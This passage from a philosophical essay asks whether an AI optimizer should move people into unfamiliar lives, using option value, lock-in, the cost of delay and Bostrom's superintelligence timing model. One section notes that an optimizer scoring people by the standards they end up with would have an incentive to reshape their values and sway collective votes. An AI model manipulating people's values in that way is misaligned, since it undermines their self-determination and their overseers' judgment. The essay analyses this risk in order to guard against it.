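Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the preference on psychology. People become attached to things in their lives, including things of little value, and breaking an attachment hurts, which is a reason to favour things people are attached to over things nobody is attached to. But in the case of A and B, B's high score for felt experience may already include the pain of moving. An optimizer could also weaken the attachment before the move so that breaking it didn't hurt. If pain were the only reason to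 keep the friendships, this would remove the objection, but most people would think it made the move worse.

### Cohen, Agar and human enhancement

Cohen applied his view to changes in human nature. He imagined a man who replaces defective parts of his body, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones until much of him is artificial, and called the scene "ghastly". He also discussed using genetic manipulation to eliminate envy. He would not want to remove all our bad features, partly because they help make human beings the particular valuable creatures we cherish.

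Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think that this is a better objection to enhancement than many older ones, because it doesn't depend on religion or on the idea that unnatural things are wrong. But they conclude that it can't support a sweeping ban, because a large enough benefit can outweigh the bias, although we should still lament what we lose. Some enhancements may also preserve valuable features of human beings, in which case conservatism supports them. They think Cohen's argument provides, at most, some plausible limits on how people should pursue enhancement. For an optimizer, one such limit might be to add delight to someone's existing friendships instead of replacing them. That would rule out B but not D, provided that the deeper friendships in D are with the same people.

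In a later chapter, *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) consider a different basis for resisting radical change. People might be partial to human nature because it is theirs, as they are to their families, even if it has no special value in itself. This would explain why a human might refuse B, but it is less clear why an AI system should share the partiality unless it is acting on behalf of people who do.

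The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that radical enhancement would give up goods that belong to human ways of living. In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies reports that Agar expects such enhancement to change people's values so much that they might not mind the loss afterwards, but thinks they still have a reason to resist enhancement now. Davies explains that Agar is concerned less with whether the same individual survives than with what makes our continued existence meaningful or valuable.

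Even defenders of the licence argument have to admit that someone who moves to B gives up some goods, and Agar explains why she can't dismiss this loss on the ground that she won't miss them. But the loss makes B determinately worse overall only if every admissible reading gives close friendship and agency enough weight to outweigh the delight. If the values she would hold in B also correspond to an admissible reading, the comparison remains indeterminate, because B is worse by her current values but better by the values she would hold there. Agar's conclusion then depends on giving priority to her current values, which applies Cohen's conservatism to values instead of statues.

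Agar's argument also depends on a prediction about how much people's values would change, and Davies doubts the changes would be as severe as Agar expects. Davies finds the worry most plausible for radical cognitive enhancement, which might endanger people's relationships with those they love. He doesn't find it plausible even for radical slowing of ageing, since a longer life need not affect what people care about most. The centuries of good health in D are therefore less of a problem than B's shallow attachments, even though both lives are equally unfamiliar.

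### People already in B and people not yet born

Conservatism gives weaker reasons for keeping humanity as a whole in lives like A, because once someone lives in B, her new pleasures and routines are existing things of value too. Bader makes a general version of this objection. If *y* replaces *x*, *y* gains the extra value *x* had as the existing thing, so people who should have lamented the replacement beforehand should be neutral or pleased about it afterward.

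The bias can also preserve a mistake. Suppose that an existing life always gets 10 extra points, and that on every reading someone's present life scores 60 and two possible replacements score 68 and 74. The system should move her to the life at 74, a gain of 14 points, but not to the one at 68, a gain of only 8. If it wrongly moves her to the life at 68, it should then leave her there, because moving her to the life at 74 would gain only 6. An optimizer that moved people without permission could defend the result in the same way. Nebel warns that injustice usually matters more than preservation, so the wrong done to her may justify undoing the move, but that justification doesn't come from the value of what exists.

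Cohen's principle protects only valuable things, and it is indeterminate whether Life E is one, so it is also indeterminate whether the principle gives any reason to preserve that life. B scores positively on both readings, so people in B have the same kind of claim to stay as people in A.

The preference gives even less guidance about people who don't yet exist. If an AI system is helping to plan the world into which a child will be born, and could give her a life like A or a life like B, she has no existing life to preserve. Cohen did extend his concern to things that will exist in the future, but only if they will exist whatever we choose. Bader argues that this causes trouble when something is certain to exist but we decide which thing it will be. Whichever we choose will have the same protection, so the protection can't help us choose. The same problem arises in choosing between the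 child's possible lives.

Bostrom and Ord also apply the reversal test to such choices. Someone who thinks newborns should be neither more nor less intelligent than they are now has to explain why the present distribution is best. Similarly, someone who insists that every future child should have exactly as much delight and exactly as much agency as people have in A can't defend this by saying that the child would lose the life she has.

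A conservative can still appeal to things that exist before the child is born. On Nebel's account, valuable things include practices and traditions. If every new child grew up in B, the ways of living that people in A value would disappear as the older generation died, even though no one had been moved. That is a reason to keep lives like A available, but it concerns the tradition and the people attached to it, and it may be weak compared with what matters to the child. Once a generation has grown up in B and has its own history there, the same reasoning would support keeping lives like B.

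## Reversibility, waiting and the cost of stopping

Someone in Life A can usually move to Life B later, but moving back may be much harder. That gives a person a reason to stay in A for now, even if A is no better than B and she puts no special value on the life she already has. Staying also has disadvantages, which can be severe for people who are ill or in pain.

### Option value

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, introduced a way to value keeping a choice open. Suppose a landowner can clear a forest for farming now, or leave it standing and decide next year. Nobody can restore the original forest after clearing it, and nobody yet knows how much it is worth, since its plants may or may not contain valuable genetic information.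 According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, waiting has extra value if the benefits are uncertain, the decision is irreversible and the landowner can learn more by waiting.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the idea to two periods. Suppose that the landowner leaves the forest alone in the first period. If she expects to learn nothing, she can only compare the average benefits of clearing it later and keeping it. If she will learn the true benefits first, she can pick whichever option turns out better. The chance to learn is therefore worth

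average of max(*clear*, *keep*) − max(average of *clear*, average of *keep*).

This is the option value. It can't be negative, because a landowner who learns something can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. It also doesn't depend on her disliking risk. But Fisher points out that postponing the decision has value only because she learns by waiting.

### Ten periods in A or B

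Suppose a person has ten periods left to live and only A and B are available. In A she scores 60 per period on either reading. In B she scores 90 per period on felt experience and 40 on relationships and agency. After one period, the people concerned will settle on one of the two readings, with an equal chance of either, and apply it to all ten periods. The table shows her total under four policies.

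| Policy | If they settle on felt experience | If they settle on relationships and agency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never move | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Move irreversibly now | 900 | 400 | 650 |
| Wait one period, then choose | 870 | 600 | 735 |
| Try B for one period, then choose | 900 | 580 | 740 |

If nobody expected the question to be settled, moving at once would be better on average, giving 650 against 60 + 9 × 65 = 645 for waiting a period and then moving. But someone who waits until people have settled on a reading can live in B if people choose felt experience and in A if they don't. That averages 75 in each of the nine remaining periods, so waiting is worth 60 + 9 × 75 = 735.

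By Fisher's formula, the option value is 735 − 645 = 90. The OECD instead subtracts the best result available to someone who has to commit now, which gives 735 − 650 = 85. The difference of 5 points is what she gives up on average by spending the first period in A instead of B. Fisher treats the environmental definition and a similar one from investment theory as equivalent, but they agree only if waiting in the first period would be best even for someone who expected to learn nothing, which isn't the case in this example.

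Waiting is worth less the longer people take to settle the question. If they take *k* periods, waiting yields 60*k* + 75(10 − *k*), or 750 − 15*k*, which beats the irreversible move if *k* is six or less. More generally, waiting is worthwhile only if settling the question takes less than two-thirds of the time a person has left. Someone with three periods left gains by waiting one period but only breaks even by waiting two.

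The assumption of equal chances matters less. An irreversible move becomes more attractive if people are more likely to settle on felt experience, but it is better than waiting one period only when that likelihood exceeds about 87 percent.

The averages assume that a point on one scale is worth a point on the other, but part of the case for waiting doesn't depend on this. Whichever reading people choose, waiting leaves her with at least the 600 she would have had by never moving, while the trial can leave her with 580. A system that gave priority to not making people worse off would therefore wait, even though the trial's average is 5 points higher.

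### What waiting can settle when there is no fact

In the forest example, the answer already exists and the landowner only has to find it. The OECD notes that there is nothing to gain by delay if nothing can remove someone's ignorance. The argument for waiting is even weaker when a comparison is indeterminate, because there is no answer to find.

In that case the figure of 735 drops out, and 650 is no longer a good guide either. The 650 is an average of 900 and 400, and if no fact settles the matter, there are no chances to weight an average by, as in Williams's case of Alpha's survival. That leaves only the four totals for staying and moving, which are 600 and 600 in A and 900 and 400 in B, and the comparison between them is as indeterminate as before.

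Waiting might still reveal facts about B itself. The attachments people form there might turn out to be closer than expected, so that B scores 65 on relationships and agency instead of 40. B would then be determinately better than A, and a system that had waited could move people with a clear justification. This is ordinary option value, and it comes from ignorance about B, not from indeterminacy about well-being.

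People can also settle a concept's meaning by decision. Astronomers knew what Pluto was like, but no telescope could have shown whether it was a planet, because they had no exact definition of "planet" until they voted for one in 2006. People might make the meaning of "well-being" more exact in a similar way, or it might shift gradually as doctors, judges and families deal with new kinds of lives and come to give more weight to agency than to delight.

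The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* defends a view of this kind against philosophers who rank possible futures by formula. On this view, people settle what is worth wanting by making cases and hearing objections, and the answer they reach has authority because it survived that process. The essay also invokes John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living", which Mill valued because nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit them. When a comparison is indeterminate, experiments can show what happens to people in B, but only deliberation can settle how much those results should count.

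If people are going to settle the question by deciding it, an optimizer may use averages again, because which reading they will choose is an ordinary uncertain event, like the result of an election. Their decision counts only if they make it in a way they can accept as their own, and that takes time. This is the reason to wait, even though each period of waiting loses 15 points and the formula 750 − 15*k* is highest when *k* is zero. An optimizer couldn't get the 750 points today by tossing a coin and announcing that the winning reading is now the meaning of "well-being", because a coin toss by a machine doesn't change what people mean.

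A coin might help for another reason. In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit quotes a Piet Hein poem that recommends tossing one when you can't make up your mind, because while it is in the air you suddenly know which result you are hoping for. Someone who finds that she was hoping for B has learned which way she already leaned. If her leaning should decide the matter, this may spare her a long wait.

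A decision may also apply only to the future. Suppose people settle on relationships and agency after one period. This does not obviously make the period someone has just spent in B worse for her, since well-being had no such exact meaning at the time. If the first period stays indeterminate, the trial's 5-point lead over waiting disappears, because the whole lead came from that period.

### Moves that people could reverse but don't

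The trial is worth 740 only if people return to A when they should. Ullmann-Margalit gives a reason to think that many won't. She compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. She suggests that very small and very big decisions may also need separate treatment. According to Marcus Arvan's encyclopedia entry *Transformative Experiences* (2020), she regards big decisions as "core affecting", much like Paul's personally transformative experiences. Such a decision leaves the chooser with no stable utility function, meaning no single scale of preferences that covers the time both before and after it. The figures in the ten-period example depend on such a scale.

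Ullmann-Margalit's example is a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had predicted, and was happy. Old Person didn't want New Person's preferences, but New Person approved of having them. She asks who could say whether he decided rightly, and on whose behalf.

Having a child is irreversible and can change what people value, but a move that people can undo may change their values too. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* cites the social psychologist Anat Bardi, whose research suggests that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join. An emigrant who is free to return may therefore come to prefer staying. Similarly, an AI system could always let people return from B to A, but people might never choose to. Its designers could then truthfully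 call the move reversible, although it would have the effects of a permanent one.

The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* describes reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far the effects would fade if we stopped causing them and how far we could undo them by trying. A move to B is hard to reverse in both ways, because the new values won't fade while the person lives in the surroundings that produced them, and the person best placed to undo the change no longer wants to.

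In the ten-period example, even a small effect of this kind makes the trial worse than waiting. Among people who would have settled on relationships and agency if they had waited in A, let *s* be the share who come to prefer felt experience after living in B and therefore stay there. Judged by the reading they would otherwise have chosen, each of them ends up with 400 instead of 580. Since half of all people would have chosen that reading, the trial's average falls to 740 − 90*s*. Waiting gives 735, so the trial is worse if *s* exceeds one in eighteen. If everyone in that half changes their mind, the trial averages 650, the same as an irreversible move.

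If an optimizer instead scored people's lives by the standards they ended up with, everyone whose mind had changed would score 900, and a trial that converted everybody would look better than any other policy in the table. The optimizer would have an incentive to make people's standards fit the life it had given them. To avoid this, its designers would have to fix the standards before the trial begins, or have people who haven't tried B judge the results.

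Returning may also fail to restore what the person had. The OECD gives the example of a forest that grows back on farmland. It may look like the original, but its ecology will differ. Friends who drift away while someone is in B may not come back. If her restored life scored 58 on relationships and agency instead of 60, the trial would average 731, and waiting would again be better.

Lock-in can spread from individuals to a whole society. Suppose 100 people will vote on how to understand well-being, and 49 favour felt experience while 51 favour relationships and agency. If an AI system gives two members of the larger group a trial of B and both change their minds, the result changes for all 100, including the 98 who never left A. The system might not have intended to influence the vote. Ullmann-Margalit observes that even decisions people make only once or twice in their lives, such as marrying,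 are common across a society, and that institutions can encourage people to make them in a particular way. An AI system that offered B to millions of people could do the same.

Changes in ordinary usage could have the same effect without a vote. If most people lived in B, they would probably use "well-being" mainly for felt experience, and "B is better than A" might become true in their language. This wouldn't show that the system had been right to move them, because if the system had kept them in A, usage might have settled the other way and made "A is better than B" true.

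A defender of the licence argument could object that people in A are no more neutral than people in B, because A gave them their values too. This is a fair point, but people in B are still worse judges of what the optimizer has done. The optimizer picked B, and living in B makes people approve of B, so their approval results from the choice they are judging. A society that wants its decision to carry weight should therefore settle the question before many people move, and keep trials small enough that the participants can't determine the result.

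### The cost of delay

Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. A year that someone spends in a worse life than she could have had cannot be recovered. The OECD makes the same point about climate policy, where spending too early may waste money and waiting too long may cause permanent warming. Anyone who values keeping options open also has to count the options that are lost by waiting.

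Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that if advanced technology could support vast numbers of happy people across the reachable universe, each year without it prevents an enormous number of good lives. Even so, a long delay can be worthwhile if it makes settling the universe more likely. If the universe stays usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses only about 1 percent of its value, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of ever settling the universe from 98 to 99 percent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom sums up the earlier paper as showing that even very long delays can be best, from an impersonal point of view, if they reduce existential risk.

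Writers now typically use "astronomical waste" for the cost of an expansion that fails or goes wrong, not of one that comes late, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that reducing existential risk shouldn't be people's only priority, because they can also shape the long-term future in other ways. Influencing which reading of well-being powerful AI systems adopt could be one of those ways. But if the comparison between A and B is indeterminate, a universe full of people in B is a flawed expansion on one reading and an excellent one on the other, so the argument from waste doesn't tell us whether to prevent it.

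The 2026 paper is about people alive now, who can't wait ten million years. Bostrom writes that about 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't a safe baseline. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette, because the patient is also in danger without the operation. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would either kill everyone at once, with probability *x*, or cut death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people about 1,400 years. Launching it increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so any risk below about 97 percent is acceptable on this measure.

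Bostrom's formula for the highest acceptable risk of universal death also allows for differences in the quality of life before and after, so it can be used to test the effect of indeterminacy. If life before is like A and life afterwards is like B, life afterwards is 1.5 times as good on felt experience and two-thirds as good on relationships and agency. Putting each ratio into the formula gives the highest acceptable risk on that measure.

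| Life expectancy afterwards | Same quality as now | B, judged by felt experience | B, judged by relationships and agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.1% | 95.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 55.6% | 0% |

The choice of reading hardly matters when the gain in lifespan is enormous, but it almost entirely determines the answer when the gain is small. But the first row doesn't support moving anyone into B, because nearly all of the gain comes from not dying, and people could have the same medicine while living lives like A. A much longer life of a kind people already value is probably better on every reading, though someone who thinks that a life loses its shape after a few centuries would disagree. So the largest loss from halting AI systems altogether is determinate, and a system could avoid it without making any indeterminate moves.

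Bostrom's models of timing also resemble the ten-period example. Launching early is best if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longest when progress is in between, but it is usually no more than a few years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is sluggish. He summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system. A developer could likewise quickly work out how to create B or D, then pause before anyone moves permanently. He adds that tests are valuable only if the results influence what decision-makers do, which is also true of a trial of B.

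In the model, the best launch date varies from person to person. Old and sick people, and those whose lives are going badly, have more reason to want an early launch. In the ten-period example, too, a long public debate about well-being is worst for people with little time left, and some of them will die before it ends.

In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom emphasises that the analysis leaves out other important factors, and he doesn't present it as a final verdict. He also appears to have written a reply under another posting of the paper, saying he wouldn't argue that considering only existing people is the correct stance. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström finds arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is one of the existing people whose interests the model is meant to count, and at 58 he worries that AI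 will kill him before he reaches 65.

Delay can prolong suffering even if nobody dies. The precautionary argument still allows cures, but "stay in the clear region" can be a bad rule for people who are not in A. Suppose a woman in constant pain scores 20 on felt experience and 30 on relationships and agency, and medicine can't return her to anything like A. B, with scores of 90 and 40, is determinately better for her. The comparison that matters is between the lives available to her, so a system that refused to move her because B is unfamiliar, or because its comparison with A is indeterminate, would leave her in a life that is worse on every reading.

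### Whether stopping forgoes most of the possible value

Even a world without pain or early death might be only a small part of what is possible. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that a near-best future is hard to reach, like a small island that an expedition has to find. It calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. It argues that even a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, with almost no war or suffering, could fall far short of the best. An optimizer that never left the clear region might produce something like this utopia.

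Forethought concludes that there is often no safe option, partly because of the pattern that Scott Alexander described. Accounts of well-being that agree about ordinary lives would have very different implications for a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds. A future full of "happiness machines" in permanent bliss might be almost worthless if knowledge and autonomy matter, while a future of rich human lives might be a huge waste of resources if only pleasure matters. Forethought also warns that a society too anxious about moral error could become overbearing and risk-averse, and cause great harm that way.

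This is a serious objection to any rule that assumes nothing is lost by stopping. Suppose an optimizer could create lives that score 6,000 on felt experience and 40 on relationships and agency. A future of people in A would then have 1 percent of its possible value judged by felt experience, though A would still be the better life judged by relationships and agency. Forethought describes choosing the wrong understanding of well-being as a possible catastrophe, which assumes that one understanding is right. If it is indeterminate which understanding is right, stopping at A doesn't determinately lose 99 percent of the future's possible value.

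The essay's argument is stronger where several goods can improve together. In its toy model, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03, so a future that does moderately well on every factor has little of the possible value. Armstrong's log mix in effect multiplies scores too, and it ranked A level with B and well below D. By that measure, A has about 47 percent of D's value, just short of "mostly great", so refusing D loses a lot and refusing B loses nothing. Multiplication is only one way of combining goods, though, and it is contestable.

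Forethought uses gambles to measure these quantities. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between it and near-term extinction is better than the certainty of the other. Forethought accepts that its conclusion is not intuitively obvious on this definition. The conclusion implies that we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between the best future and extinction to many guaranteed futures that seem truly wonderful. Anyone who would refuse that gamble has a reason to think that stopping loses less value than Forethought suggests.

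William MacAskill offers another reason to think so in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). He objects to theories on which the best use of resources is to make as many copies as possible of whichever life yields the most well-being. On the view he calls saturationism, each further life or experience adds less value if many similar ones already exist, and the total for each kind approaches an upper limit. He compares the range of possible experiences to a colour wheel lit by many tiny lamps, where near-duplicate lives add less and less light to their part of the wheel and a good future lights up as much of it as possible.

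As an illustration, suppose that *n* similar lives are worth *Kn*/(*K* + *n*), where *K* is a billion. A million such lives are worth almost a million, a billion are worth half a billion, and a trillion are worth slightly less than a billion. Increasing the population from a billion to a trillion therefore almost doubles its value. Dividing a billion people equally between two very different kinds of life raises their total value from half a billion to about two-thirds of a billion.

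This view makes the waste from a smaller or later expansion much less astronomical if the extra lives would have been much alike. An optimizer that stopped before filling the universe with copies of one delightful life would lose little. But the same view counts keeping everyone in lives like A as a loss, because unprecedented lives would add kinds of value that don't exist yet. It therefore gives an optimizer some reason to let a few people live in B, and less reason to move everyone there.

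Saturationism doesn't reduce what people alive now lose through delay. In a follow-up, *The Saturation View: Some Responses*, MacAskill describes the value that levels off as "impersonal". A cure is worth just as much to the person who receives it, even if millions of others have had the same one. He also proposes that value rises roughly in proportion to the number of very similar experiences until that number becomes large, so even the impersonal value of today's lives may be far from its limit. Saturationism also needs a measure of each life's well-being to calculate total value. If it is indeterminate how well off people are in B, it is also indeterminate how much value their lives add.

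Suffering is an awkward case for saturationism. If the badness of similar pains levels off too, a billion tortured lives could be almost as bad as a trillion. The Cosmos Institute objects that if it doesn't, tiny chances of immense suffering could dominate every decision, which is one of the problems MacAskill wanted to avoid. He admits that the implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept, calls the piece a draft and doesn't claim that anyone should believe the view outright. The Cosmos Institute also complains that he chose the wheel's structure to produce the verdicts he wanted, and MacAskill says that, for now, people should treat it as mathematics that generates those verdicts. So saturationism is better as a reason to doubt the largest estimates of waste than as a way to calculate the right one.

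### Giving up B and giving up D

Much of the disagreement about stopping comes from counting two different costs as one. The next table gives totals over ten periods when D may also be available.

| Path | Felt experience | Relationships and agency |
|---|---|---|
| A throughout | 600 | 600 |
| B throughout | 900 | 400 |
| D throughout | 950 | 800 |
| A for three periods, then D | 845 | 740 |
| B for three periods, then D | 935 | 680 |

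If a system keeps someone in A when it could have moved her to D, she loses 350 points on one reading of well-being and 200 on the other. She loses 35 and 20 points for each period of delay. No later decision about what well-being means could make up for this, because it is a loss on every reading. If only B is available, she loses 300 points on felt experience by staying in A but keeps 200 on relationships and agency that she would have lost by moving, so it is indeterminate whether she has lost anything overall. A rule that forbids all unprecedented lives would keep her from both D and B, while a rule that forbids only indeterminate moves would still let her move to D.

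If a move to B is permanent and D will become available after one period, she should wait, because one period in A followed by nine in D gives 915 and 780, which is better on both readings than moving to B now. If D is two periods away, waiting gives 880 and 760. Moving to B at once is then better on felt experience, and the comparison is indeterminate again. So waiting for D can be worthwhile without anyone settling the concept of well-being, but its value falls quickly as the delay grows.

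B is harder to refuse if it is the only way to reach D. Suppose people have to live in B for three periods before anyone can create D. The first step is indeterminate, but the path as a whole gives 935 and 680 and is determinately better than staying in A. This remains true if the stay in B lasts up to four periods. Lock-in is also less of a problem. Someone who has come to care only about felt experience won't go back to A, but she will still want to move on to D, which scores 95 against B's 90.

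The danger is that D never arrives. If D is her only way out of B, the path is better than staying in A on the relationships reading only if the chance of D is above about 71 percent. If she could and would return to A after three periods, a chance of about 43 percent is enough. An optimizer that promises D to get people into B should therefore have to show how likely D is and how many of the people who wanted to leave B have left.
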